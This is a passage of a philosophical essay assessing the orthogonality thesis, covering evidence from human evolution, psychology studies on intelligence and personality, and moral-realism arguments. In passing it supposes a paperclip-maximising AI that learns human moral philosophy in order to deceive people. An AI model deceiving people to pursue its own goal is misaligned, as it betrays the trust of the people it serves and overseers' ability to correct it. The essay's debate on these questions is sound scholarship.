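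The argument fails at step 6. The earlier steps show that intelligence does not lead to one particular goal, but it could still lead to another. Suppose every sufficiently intelligent creature came to care only about everyone's welfare, whatever process had produced the creature. Steps 1 to 5 could all be true in that world, yet intelligence would completely determine what such creatures wanted.

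Step 7 has another gap. Even if intelligence does not determine a mind's goals, the possible goals might still fall within a narrow range. Similarly, a coin's weight does not determine which side it lands on, but there are still only two sides.

Some people go further than step 7. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* describes a slide from the modest claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and then to the conclusion that aligning AI is extremely unlikely to work. The evidence from contraception and celibacy does not support either of those later claims.

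### Two relations

The argument conflates the relation between a selecting process and the goals of the minds it produces with the relation between a mind's intelligence and its goals. People's pursuit of goals other than fitness is direct evidence about the first relation, but the orthogonality thesis is about the second.

The process–goal relation can be close while the intelligence–goal relation is loose, or the other way round. Suppose one breeder selects creatures for making paperclips, another selects them for singing, and each always gets creatures that want exactly what she selected for, however clever they are. The process–goal relation is then perfect, but you can't infer anything about a creature's goals from its intelligence. Now suppose instead that every clever creature becomes devoted to everyone's welfare, whatever it was selected for. For clever creatures, the process–goal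 relation then fails and the intelligence–goal relation is as close as it could be. The orthogonality thesis is false in this second case, and we would expect to see departures like the human departure from fitness.

The orthogonality thesis would be easier to defend if selection always gave agents the goal it selected for. According to Armstrong, anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have some goal *G* must also think that no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent. If selection were that reliable, a supporter of the thesis could answer by describing a process that selects for *G*. The human case suggests that selection is less reliable than this reply requires.

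Critics of the thesis sometimes conflate the relations too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes how evolution built layers of "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. Pain, for example, can stop an animal from repeating a mistake before the mistake kills it. These selectors help explain why organisms' values roughly track fitness, but a different process might build equally intelligent minds with different internal mechanisms.

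A different confusion appears in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a forum discussion that Armstrong opened in 2012 to collect arguments for his paper. One commenter suggests citing evolution as a powerful optimiser that is "superhuman in some ways, yet quite amoral". Jacob Cannell asks what lesson we should draw, given that the same amoral process produced humans and their morals. His question is fair, because we can't infer what a process's products will want from the process's lack of morals. Evolution is also a poor example of an intelligent agent with amoral goals, since it does not predict or plan, as Bostrom's sense of intelligence requires.

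### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how much the departure from fitness can tell us. The numbers are invented for illustration. Take three hypotheses:

- A: any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible.
- B: intelligent minds converge on moral goals.
- C: intelligent minds keep the objective that selected them.

Natural selection shaped humans, yet they generally do not have making copies of their genes as a final goal. If C were true, this would be very surprising. People are obviously unlike the agents imagined in *Thou Art Godshatter*, who care only about inclusive genetic fitness and eat only because they have reasoned that reproduction requires food.

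Some people have held C. Discover recounts that people in the 1970s summed up sociobiology, a theory of human social behaviour, by saying that the brain is a fitness maximiser. The magazine considers this plainly wrong.

The observation is unsurprising if B is true, because minds that had converged on moral goals would not have copying their genes as their final goal. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives an account of human history that is consistent with B. In that account, reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, and people then used it to question their own desires and to build institutions that pursue "higher ends than mere inclusive genetic fitness".

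Suppose we initially consider the three hypotheses equally likely, and the probability of the observation is 0.9 if A is true, 0.9 if B is true and 0.05 if C is true. These three probabilities are called likelihoods. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
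|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: any pairing is possible | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.49 |
| B: convergence on moral goals | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.49 |
| C: minds keep the selecting objective | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.03 |

(The posteriors add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The observation nearly eliminates C and raises the probabilities of A and B equally, each from a third to almost a half. A supporter of the thesis could truthfully say that it has made A more probable, but A is still no more probable than B. More examples of the same kind wouldn't change this, because each one multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.9/0.9, which is 1.

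How much A gains also depends on the prior we gave C. If we had given C a prior of only 0.02 and divided the rest equally, A would have risen from 0.49 to a little under 0.50. People who hope that a superintelligent machine will turn out good without anyone's help usually believe something like B, so an argument that refutes C should not change their minds much.

The likelihoods are open to dispute. A is only a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't predict what natural selection will produce. Giving it a likelihood of 0.9 requires an extra assumption, such as that selection tends to give creatures proxy goals. A and C could both be true if evolution always passed on its objective but engineers could build minds with any goal they liked. They are rivals in the calculation because A there includes the assumption that evolved minds need not share evolution's objective.

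If B applies to minds as intelligent as ours, its likelihood may also be too high, because it would then predict that people want moral things, but people also want ice cream and status. Suppose people's particular mixture of goals has probability 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B. The odds would shift to 3 to 2 in favour of A. This evidence comes from what people want instead of gene copies, and we would have it even if we had never heard of natural selection.

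### The span of human motivations

Armstrong makes a separate argument from the variety of things people want. His list includes saints, firefighters and conceptual artists, but also serial killers, foot-fetishists, people who eat parts of their own bodies, and the crowds who once enjoyed watching torture and executions. He thinks a glance through a book of famous people's lives would show the same variety, even though those people were generally acceptable enough to their societies to become prominent.

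This argument is directly about how intelligence relates to goals. The people on the list had human intelligence and wanted very different things. Since whatever has happened is possible, one person who wanted something is enough to prove that human intelligence can be combined with that desire, however rare it is.

Armstrong then argues that if we can build human-level AI at all, we could build one with any goal that a human being has ever had. The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind, which would have the same goals as that person if the copy were faithful.

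For other kinds of AI, he gives three reasons to think the step is plausible. Evolution has already produced minds like ours, so an evolutionary method of building AI could produce them too. Human minds are also our only real model of general intelligence, so designers will probably imitate them. And we understand human goals best, so they should be the easiest to try to implement.

The last of these reasons is doubtful. We may understand human goals better than any others and still be unable to write them down. Bostrom expects that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human-like values. If so, an ordinary human mix of goals, such as loving one's family and enjoying gossip, may be harder to reproduce in a machine than a single goal that no human has ever had. This makes Armstrong's step less secure for machines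 that are not copies of people, though it doesn't show that an AI with human goals is impossible.

Emulation makes it much safer to infer an AI's possible goals from human goals, but it limits which goals the AI could have. Wei Dai, a commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, points out that uploaded people would have motives close to those of existing humans, apart from random drift or corruption. It seems impossible to him to create an upload who wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Other methods of building AI would have their own restrictions, and in 2012 he thought it was too early to know which methods would succeed. So one human having had a goal is good evidence that a copy of that human could have it, but the copy would also have the person's other goals.

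Nobody on Armstrong's list has only one final goal. A serial killer, for example, also wants to eat and may care about his dog. His existence shows that a mind with human intelligence can have killing as one of its final goals, but not that such a mind could want only to kill, the way a paperclip maximiser wants only paperclips.

The list also mixes final goals with other things. One firefighter may do the job to save lives, while another does it for the wages or the excitement. Armstrong himself says people's instrumental goals seem far more varied than their final ones. Some of the variety in how people live may therefore come from different ways of getting the same few things, such as approval, comfort and love. The people who watched executions for fun are better evidence, since most of them had no obvious further aim.

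Armstrong thinks designers could go well beyond the goals people have had. They could take an AI modelled on a saint and reward it for ever more saintly behaviour, or run whole societies of fast AIs under different social pressures and see what they came to want. They might also edit a goal directly. His example is a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poorer countries, who neither meets the people she saves nor wants to. Designers would replace "saving lives" in her mind with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". The example fits because she already works to increase a number without contact with the people it counts. But he admits that this suggestion is more speculative, and there is no evidence from humans that the edit would leave the rest of her mind working.

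### A tight cluster

Armstrong calls the space of human motivations vast, whereas Bostrom says that human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" among possible minds. Bostrom argues that the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem enormously different to us only because we are used to judging people against other people. If their brains lay side by side, we might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope we would see the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron.

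Similar anatomy is only partial evidence of similar goals, because brains that look alike could still work differently. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that small visible differences can have profound effects. Still, the range of human goals can be both vast by everyday standards and tiny compared with everything possible. Armstrong agrees that it is very small compared with the range of possible AI goals.

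If human minds do form a tight cluster, the variety among them covers very little of the range of possible minds that the orthogonality thesis is about. Observing people gives us good evidence about minds like Arendt's and Hill's, but none about whether an intelligent mind could want only to count sand.

People have the same kind of brain and the same evolutionary history, which weakens the argument that intelligence leads minds to similar goals. Almost everyone cares about their children and their reputation, but this shared biology could explain that even if intelligence had no effect on goals. Bostrom would not be surprised if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, because they too would have evolved. Finding such aliens would widen our sample of minds, but the sample would still contain only evolved ones.

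Yudkowsky's argument about the rest of the space of possible minds does not depend on observing people. He imagines a space in which a million bits specify each design, so that there are 2^1,000,000 designs. The claim that no mind has a given property is false if even one design has it, so it has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false. This is a useful corrective to the assumption that an AI, like a person, would have no reason to make paperclips if it didn't enjoy it.

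The size of the space of possible minds is weak evidence for the thesis, though. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument would apply to any property of a mind, including believing that 2 + 2 = 5. Some possible mind may believe this, but we might still expect it to be feeble or defective. A sceptic could say the same of minds that want only paperclips. Even if there are many possible designs, someone still has to show that at least one is both intelligent and devoted to paperclips.

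### Eight billion people are not eight billion samples

Hardly any of the billions of people in the world value copies of their genes as a final goal. Because these observations have the same causes, they are much less informative than billions of independent ones would be.

A linguist who interviewed a million Japanese speakers would find that nearly all of them put the verb last. She would have proved that a language can do this, but she would have learned very little about how many languages do, because everyone she interviewed spoke the same one.

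People's goals have common causes too. All humans inherited their brains from the same ancestral populations, and natural selection shaped those brains in broadly similar conditions. Culture then makes the people of one time and place more alike. A commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* says that large numbers of people came to abhor torture as we do only recently in history. If that is right, whole societies changed their attitudes together, and the thousands of people in a crowd at an execution are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence about what a mind can enjoy.

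Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated samples lose. Suppose we want to estimate the average value of some trait, such as how much intelligent minds care about reputation, and that any two of our *n* observations have a correlation of ρ. The observations are then worth only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, eight billion people are worth about two independent minds. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about ten. Adding more people never takes the figure above 1/ρ. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for human goals, measured against the whole range of minds that might exist, but if Bostrom is right about the cluster it is probably high.

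To estimate how often a process produces minds that do not share its objective, it makes sense to count processes rather than individual minds. As far as anyone knows, natural selection has produced only one species that can understand what selection favoured, so humans provide one case. Suppose we start by treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the mismatch has occurred in all *n* of the independent cases we have seen, the probability that it will occur in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 2/3 for one case, whereas counting eight billion people as separate cases would make us almost certain.

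None of this affects Armstrong's use of a single human to show that a goal is possible. The number and independence of the samples matter for estimating how common an outcome is.

### Beyond human intelligence

The human evidence covers only minds of roughly human intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis is also about far more intelligent minds. To apply the evidence to them, a supporter needs a further premise, such as that whatever allows people's goals to vary will continue to do so as intelligence increases. Humans cannot provide direct evidence for this premise. Similarly, water stays liquid from 20 to 90°C, and someone who had never heated it further might not expect it to boil.

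Armstrong says the thesis seems most vulnerable at the superhuman level, because the process used to make a superintelligent AI, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, might be unable to produce some goals. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. Incompleteness means that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have. Convergence means that all such superintelligences would have a goal from a set narrower than the range of current human motivations.

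The variety of human goals does not rule out convergence, because goals could vary widely at our level of intelligence and narrow as minds became much more intelligent. It does not rule out incompleteness either, because the superintelligences we could build might be able to have any goal a human has ever had and still be unable to want only paperclips.

One way to extend the human evidence is to imagine improving a real person. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, Armstrong says he plans to take highly capable people with pathological motives and imagine boosting their speed. Suppose we emulated a brilliant murderer and ran the copy a thousand times faster. He could do a thousand years of planning in a year, but the faster hardware would not give him a new reason to stop killing people.

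This is a good reply to someone who thinks that computing power by itself makes a mind kind. But someone who believes in convergence may think that long reflection changes people's goals, and the fast murderer would have a lot of time to reflect. The example also covers only speed, and not other kinds of improvement, such as grasping ideas that no human can. Bostrom says that an AI made from a human template might keep some of the person's motivations even after being enhanced to superintelligence, but he urges caution because the uploading or the enhancement could corrupt them.

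Another possible premise is that intelligent minds will protect their final goals as they become more intelligent. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, because it would make fewer if it stopped. But Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. A supporter who relies on this premise must therefore argue, without support from the human case, that more capable minds would behave differently from us.

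The missing premise is also a problem for convergence. Someone who believes in convergence can always say that people are not yet intelligent enough for it to take effect. But then the behaviour of clever people, whether cruel or kind, cannot count as evidence for or against it.

### What the human case does for each claim

The variety of human goals supports the possibility claim more than it supports the other claims. Each goal a person has had shows that a mind of human intelligence can have that goal, at least alongside that person's other goals. The human departure from fitness also shows that a mind can understand what it was selected for without wanting it. Extending the claim to a goal such as making paperclips, or to minds much more intelligent than ours, requires further arguments about how people could build minds.

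Neither argument from humans does much for the no-extra-cost claim, which is Yudkowsky's claim that a mind that wants something for its own sake can pursue it at least as well as a mind that somebody has hired. Testing this would require a comparison between the two. It may look as if selection has already run the test, because it gave our ancestors desires for food and sex instead of a desire for gene copies, as though wanting gene copies directly would have worked badly. But an ancestor whom somebody had paid to spread her genes would have been just as helpless, since nobody knew what genes were. The difficulty lay in the task itself, and the no-extra-cost claim allows for that. (Some critics draw a different conclusion from the same fact, that certain architectures cannot hold certain goals.)

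The departure from fitness is most relevant to the likely-outcome claim, which is about what real processes produce. Evolution is one real process that produced intelligent minds without making what it favoured their final goal, which is a reason not to assume that other processes will do better. It is much weaker evidence that they will produce arbitrary goals, because what most people want is closely connected to what helped their ancestors reproduce. How far this applies to AI depends on how similar training is to evolution, and the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that, if the analogy holds, we should expect AIs to be much more likely to do just what training selected them to do.

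The departure of human goals from genetic fitness is almost no evidence that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. If nobody has gene copies as a final goal, then P(*g* | *i*) = P(*g*) = 0 for that goal at every level of intelligence. Independence holds trivially, and we learn nothing about goals that some people have and others lack. Armstrong's list of what people have wanted does not help either, because it does not include how intelligent they were. The list would be the same if all the saints on it had been more intelligent than the serial killers. Finding out whether intelligence and goals are related among humans requires measuring both in the same people.

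## Whether more intelligent people have different goals

Both sides of this question usually begin with famous people. Armstrong starts his paper with scientists and mathematicians, who are stereotypically clever, and finds that their morals vary widely. He counts Darwin and, private life aside, Einstein as humanitarians. He describes the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral, Newton as vindictive and Edison as belligerent in business. Few scientists have had the chance to do real evil, but Armstrong names some who have done it, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs to people, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. He says only that these examples "hint" that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics.

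In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats history as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. He admits that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious professorships, but claims they were mostly second-rate and resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideology. He names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis", and thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted smarter people. He proposes replacing orthogonality with the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", according to which intelligence can exist without good goals, but normally only if something has separated the two.

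We can learn little from either set of names. Everyone on Armstrong's list is highly intelligent, so we can't tell whether less intelligent people are kinder or crueller. Aaronson compares two groups, but he gives no figures, and his claim could be true even if ability made no difference. Suppose a country has 100 first-rate academics and 2,000 second-rate ones, and one in ten of each group joins the Nazis. Then 200 of the 210 academic Nazis, or about 95 per cent, would be second-rate.

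There were also more exceptions than Aaronson mentions. Philipp Lenard, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, and the gifted mathematician Oswald Teichmüller were both committed Nazis, and both are on Armstrong's list of scientists who behaved evilly. The regime also drove out Jewish academics. Hans Bethe and Lise Meitner, whom Aaronson credits to the Allies, had fled from it. They could not have joined the Nazis even if they had wanted to, so we can't attribute their choice of side to their intelligence. Some of the mediocre academics who stayed may have joined the party to get the jobs that the exiles had left. Stalin was among the winners of the war, and its outcome depended on factories, oil and manpower as well as on scientists.

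### Reading a correlation

Psychologists usually express the relation between two measurements as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no straight-line relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance in one measurement that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. If intelligence and altruism had a correlation of 0.2, intelligence would explain 4 per cent of the variance in altruism (0.2² = 0.04). Assuming that both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the more altruistic about 56 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

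A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. About 2 per cent of people are very altruistic, if that means more than two standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between IQ and altruism were 0.2, about 5 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 would be very altruistic, compared with 0.7 per cent of people with an IQ of 70. So even a correlation this small would refute the statistical independence claim for humans.

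### The dark triad

Psychologists have often measured intelligence alongside three traits they call the dark triad. Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate people, and narcissism is a feeling of superiority and a wish to dominate. People with any of these traits tend to be indifferent to other people's interests, so the triad is a rough measure of how little someone cares about others.

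O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposing hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that very intelligent people are more exploitative, perhaps because they can avoid the consequences of behaving badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. The data supported neither hypothesis. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all in the United States and Canada, the average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) ranged from −0.05 to 0.03.

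These samples left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and many of them consisted of students. This raises the problem of restricted range, which is that a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample are too alike. If *R* is the correlation in the whole population, and intelligence in the sample is only *u* times as spread out as in the population, the correlation in the sample will be about

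*uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²)

For example, a correlation of 0.30 would fall to about 0.16 among students whose scores were half as spread out as everyone else's.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) included offenders and had much more data on psychopathy. The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.075 across 34,253 people (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to −0.05). The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02 and could easily be zero, but fewer than 3,000 people had taken the tests for either.

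Michels also obtained the original data from seven of the psychopathy studies, which covered 966 people. The correlation was about −0.1 within most of the studies, but −0.32 when Michels pooled them. Each study may have included too narrow a range of people to show the full relation, or pooling may have created a correlation. If one study recruited violent offenders with low test scores and another recruited milder people with higher scores, the pooled data would show a strong relation even if neither group did. Michels thinks the full meta-analysis may be more credible than the seven datasets, and cites another team that corrected for restricted range and still found only a weak relation.

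A correlation near zero could also hide a curved relation. O'Boyle and colleagues suggested that moderately manipulative people might be more intelligent than average, while people with very low or very high levels of the dark traits might be less intelligent. Michels checked this for psychopathy in the pooled data and found little sign of a curve. The best curve accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in intelligence, compared with 10 per cent for a straight line.

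Even the small negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence probably doesn't reflect a difference in goals. It came mainly from the part of the psychopathy tests that covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime. Superficial charm, grandiosity and a tendency to manipulate people had no relation to intelligence. If two people want money and don't care whom they hurt to get it, the more intelligent one can probably get it from a well-paid job, while the other may steal it and get caught. Only the second will have a criminal record that raises his psychopathy score, even though their goals are the same.

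Questionnaires have a different weakness, because people may give socially desirable answers about their own scheming and callousness, as O'Boyle and colleagues warn. If clever manipulators are better at spotting which answers look bad, questionnaires will miss some of them, and the true correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism could be higher than the measured one. Asking their acquaintances would help, though a very good manipulator might fool the acquaintances too.

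### Kindness and curiosity

Studies of ordinary personality traits have involved far more people. The table gives correlations with general mental ability from Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*. Imprecise tests make correlations look weaker than they are. Stanek and Ones corrected for this, which raised the correlation for openness, for example, from 0.21 to 0.26. The second row for compassion is from a companion set of tables, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023).

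| Trait | People | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 329,621 | −0.01 |
| Cooperation | 9,513 | 0.00 |
| Lack of aggression | 23,318 | 0.00 |
| Modesty | 18,561 | −0.13 |
| Trust | 22,517 | 0.09 |
| Tolerance | 18,214 | 0.22 |
| Compassion | 357,568 | 0.26 |
| Compassion, without Project Talent | 3,021 | −0.01 |
| Openness | 280,446 | 0.26 |
| Interest in ideas | 27,990 | 0.40 |

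Agreeableness, the broad trait of being kind, polite and cooperative, has on average almost no relation to intelligence. The much larger correlation reported for compassion depends on Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students that supplied 99 per cent of the people. The correlation disappears when the other sixteen samples are analysed without it. Chance can't explain a result from 350,000 teenagers, but something about the survey's questions might. The correlation also depends on the kind of ability tested. Among nearly 42,000 people who took tests of fluid ability, which is roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, the correlation with compassion was −0.07.

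Individual studies can point in either direction. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, found in a sample of 701 people that those with higher IQs tended to be less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24). But *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness, so abler people in that sample tended to be less agreeable. Reading only one of these studies could mislead someone, and combining many studies is meant to reduce that risk. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* explains that combining studies compensates for small and non-random samples, and that researchers can also correct for restricted range. But a combined average can't remove a bias that most of the studies share.

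Openness, which includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas, is much more consistently related to intelligence. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites three meta-analyses with correlations between 0.25 and 0.33, and comparisons in which gifted adolescents scored about half a standard deviation higher than others. Part of this relation may come from how openness is measured, because some questionnaires ask people how easily they grasp difficult ideas, which is closer to rating their own intelligence than to saying what they enjoy. Part may also arise because people tend to enjoy what they are good at.

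Even so, this seems to be the best evidence against statistical independence among humans. Someone who enjoys thinking about theorems for their own sake has a final goal that someone bored by theorems lacks, and more intelligent people are more likely to have it. Whatever the cause of this correlation, it means that intelligence and final goals are not statistically independent. But people who love ideas can treat others well or badly, so the correlation is no reason to expect intelligence to bring good goals with it.

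The research is also fairly old. Stanek and Ones combined the correlations in the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, which covers studies from 1925 to 2013.

### Patience, altruism and cooperation

Economists instead infer what people want from the choices they make or say they would make. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, using questions they had checked against behaviour in experiments. On average, people with better cognitive skills were more patient, more willing to take risks, more altruistic and more trusting. But these relations differed to some extent between countries, which is a reason to suspect that schools, incomes and customs affect them, and that they are not simply effects of intelligence. The researchers also measured cognitive ability crudely, by asking people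 how good they were at maths instead of testing them.

Patience may have little to do with final goals. Economists measure it by offering people a choice between some money now and more money later. Two people may both want a house, and the one who works out that waiting a year would earn him 20 per cent will wait. The other may not do the sum, or may need the money for this month's rent. Either way, they share a goal and differ in how they pursue it. Trust is partly a belief about other people. A person who expects strangers to be honest may live among honest strangers, and he need not care about them any more than a suspicious person does.

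Altruism is more relevant to the question of goals, because giving money away suggests that the giver cares about others. But giving can also bring the giver gratitude or a good reputation, and rich people can give more without hardship.

Burks and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by being selfish. People with better cognitive skills were better at predicting what others would do. When they moved second, their choices also depended more on what the first player had done, so they were more selective about when to cooperate, but not necessarily kinder.

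This could be a sign that cleverer people care more about fairness. A second player who wanted only money would never cooperate in a single round, because the first player has already moved and can't respond. But repaying good treatment and punishing bad are useful habits in ordinary life, where people meet again, and players may bring them into the laboratory. Burks and colleagues conclude that better cognitive skills affect preferences and choices in ways that favour economic success. If so, clever people's cooperation may be largely instrumental, and we should expect less of it where it doesn't benefit them.

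### Schooling, wealth and what the tests miss

Intelligent people tend to stay in school longer and earn more, and either of these could affect how they treat others. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with years of schooling, and schooling has a correlation of 0.4 with altruism. If schooling were the only link between intelligence and altruism, their correlation would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and among people with the same amount of schooling, the more intelligent would be no more altruistic.

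Researchers usually correct for differences in schooling by comparing people who have had the same schooling, but this can hide some of the effect of intelligence on goals. If intelligence keeps people at school for longer, and school makes them kinder, then schooling is one of the ways in which intelligence changes goals. Aaronson would probably expect something like this, since he believes that education improves people's goals as well as their abilities. A survey taken at one time usually can't distinguish this effect from a case where intelligence and schooling both depend on having rich parents.

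For the same reasons, the number of children people have is a poor guide to how intelligence affects their goals. Intelligent people might have smaller families because long training left them with fewer children than they wanted, or larger ones because they could afford them. Family size may also affect test scores, since people from small families did better at school in the Swedish study. A link between intelligence and family size therefore would not show that intelligence changes how much people care about children, let alone about copies of their genes.

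Intelligence tests are also a limited measure of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. They mostly consist of short problems with definite answers. A person can do well on them but be bad at running a business, winning people over or carrying out a ten-year plan, which are the abilities that matter most if one is worried about what a mind might do. The tests have some connection with planning, since Burks and colleagues found that cognitive skills, particularly the ability to plan, predicted who would stay in a job with a large penalty for leaving early. But nobody has measured people's general ability to achieve their goals and compared it with what those goals are.

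### From people to other minds

A supporter of the orthogonality thesis can accept all these correlations. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and humans are a small and unusual sample of them. If more intelligent people were much kinder, the reason might be something about human brains, upbringing or societies that a mind built differently might lack. For example, if clever people commit fewer crimes because they can earn good salaries, we can't infer that a clever machine with no use for a salary would obey the law.

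Supporters of the thesis can reasonably reply that humans are too unusual for a correlation between intelligence and kindness to count against it. But if so, the lack of a correlation in humans would not count in its favour either.

Restricted range makes a null result weaker still. These studies cover only human intelligence, which may be a small part of the range that minds could have. Suppose that intelligence and kindness had a correlation of 0.7 in a much wider population of minds, and that the standard deviation of intelligence among humans were only a tenth as large. By the formula above, the correlation among humans would be about 0.10. Nobody knows whether these numbers are realistic or whether the relationship would be linear. But researchers would find it hard to tell a correlation of 0.10 from the effects of schooling and wealth, and many would call it negligible.

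The studies also compare different people, and hardly any follow someone whose intelligence increases. A believer in convergence could say that the differences between two adults with IQs of 100 and 130 come mostly from their genes and upbringing, and that what matters is how a mind's goals change as it comes to understand more. Testing that idea would require studying how reasoning affects the goals of a single mind.

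## Whether reasoning changes what a mind wants

Critics of the orthogonality thesis can draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact about humans that its supporters use. Natural selection shaped us to breed, but it also left us with a general ability to reason, which people have used to criticise and sometimes override their evolved drives. Critics can argue that a far better reasoner would presumably do the same with a goal such as making paperclips, and would stop once it noticed that paperclips are not worth the destruction of everything else.

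The forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* argues at length that we should expect a machine that reasons well about everything to get morality right. Its author questions whether a machine 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann could fail to see that some things aren't worth doing. We can easily imagine such a machine making paperclips, but we can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who is right about everything except evolution, and a few clever creationists do exist. We would still expect a machine that reasons well about everything to accept evolution, and the author thinks the same reasoning applies to morality.

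Aaronson argues from history that education improves people's goals, citing the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also finds it odd that the machine in the usual paperclip story masters human moral philosophy to deceive people better, yet never uses it to question its own goal. He accepts that such a machine is possible, but compares it to people with IQs of 180 who care mostly about heroin, and thinks minds like these are the exception. He is therefore arguing more against the likely-outcome claim than against the possibility claim.

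According to Aaronson, anyone who accepts the practical form of the thesis must give up the idea that knowledge makes people morally better, except those who already have roughly the right values. But that exception may cover nearly everybody. A supporter of the thesis can believe that schooling improves people because most of them already care about suffering and fairness, while doubting that it would improve a machine that cared about neither. One commenter on the post had never realised that academics thought college made students more ethical, and called the idea a hypothesis worth testing.

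### Three premises

The argument needs three premises: there are moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and discovering them moves it to act. Without the third, a mind could know all the moral facts, not care about them, and go on making paperclips. Häggström calls the combination of all three the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

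*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about values. But it also notes that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. A machine might therefore break moral laws even if it knew them as well as it knows physical laws.

The forum post gives moral realism a probability of 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent. If the thesis is false only when all three premises are true, these figures imply that, given moral realism, the other two premises have a joint probability of 0.5/0.85, or about 59 per cent. Moral realism is therefore more likely than the other two premises taken together.

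The author then tries to raise the 85 per cent with a wager. If there are no moral facts, nothing matters, so we may lose nothing by assuming that there are some. The author gives this reasoning a 50 per cent chance of being sound, puts the chance that realism is false and the wager fails at 7.5 per cent (0.15 × 0.5), and concludes that realism has a 92.5 per cent chance of being true. This is a mistake, because a good wager might give us a reason to act as if there were moral facts, but it can't make them more likely to exist, and a machine could discover them only if they did.

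The 59 per cent also looks high compared with what specialists believe. The argument needs both moral realism and internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. The survey doesn't establish whether either view is true.

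### The man who does not mind Tuesdays

The post's main example of a goal that reasoning could correct comes from Derek Parfit. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. On a Sunday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone. He has no further reason for this preference, such as believing that pain on a Tuesday is good for his soul.

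Parfit considered the preference irrational, and the post takes the same view. The man's mistake is in what he cares about, not in his calculations. A fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. If reasoning can show that this preference is mistaken, perhaps it can show the same about a devotion to paperclips.

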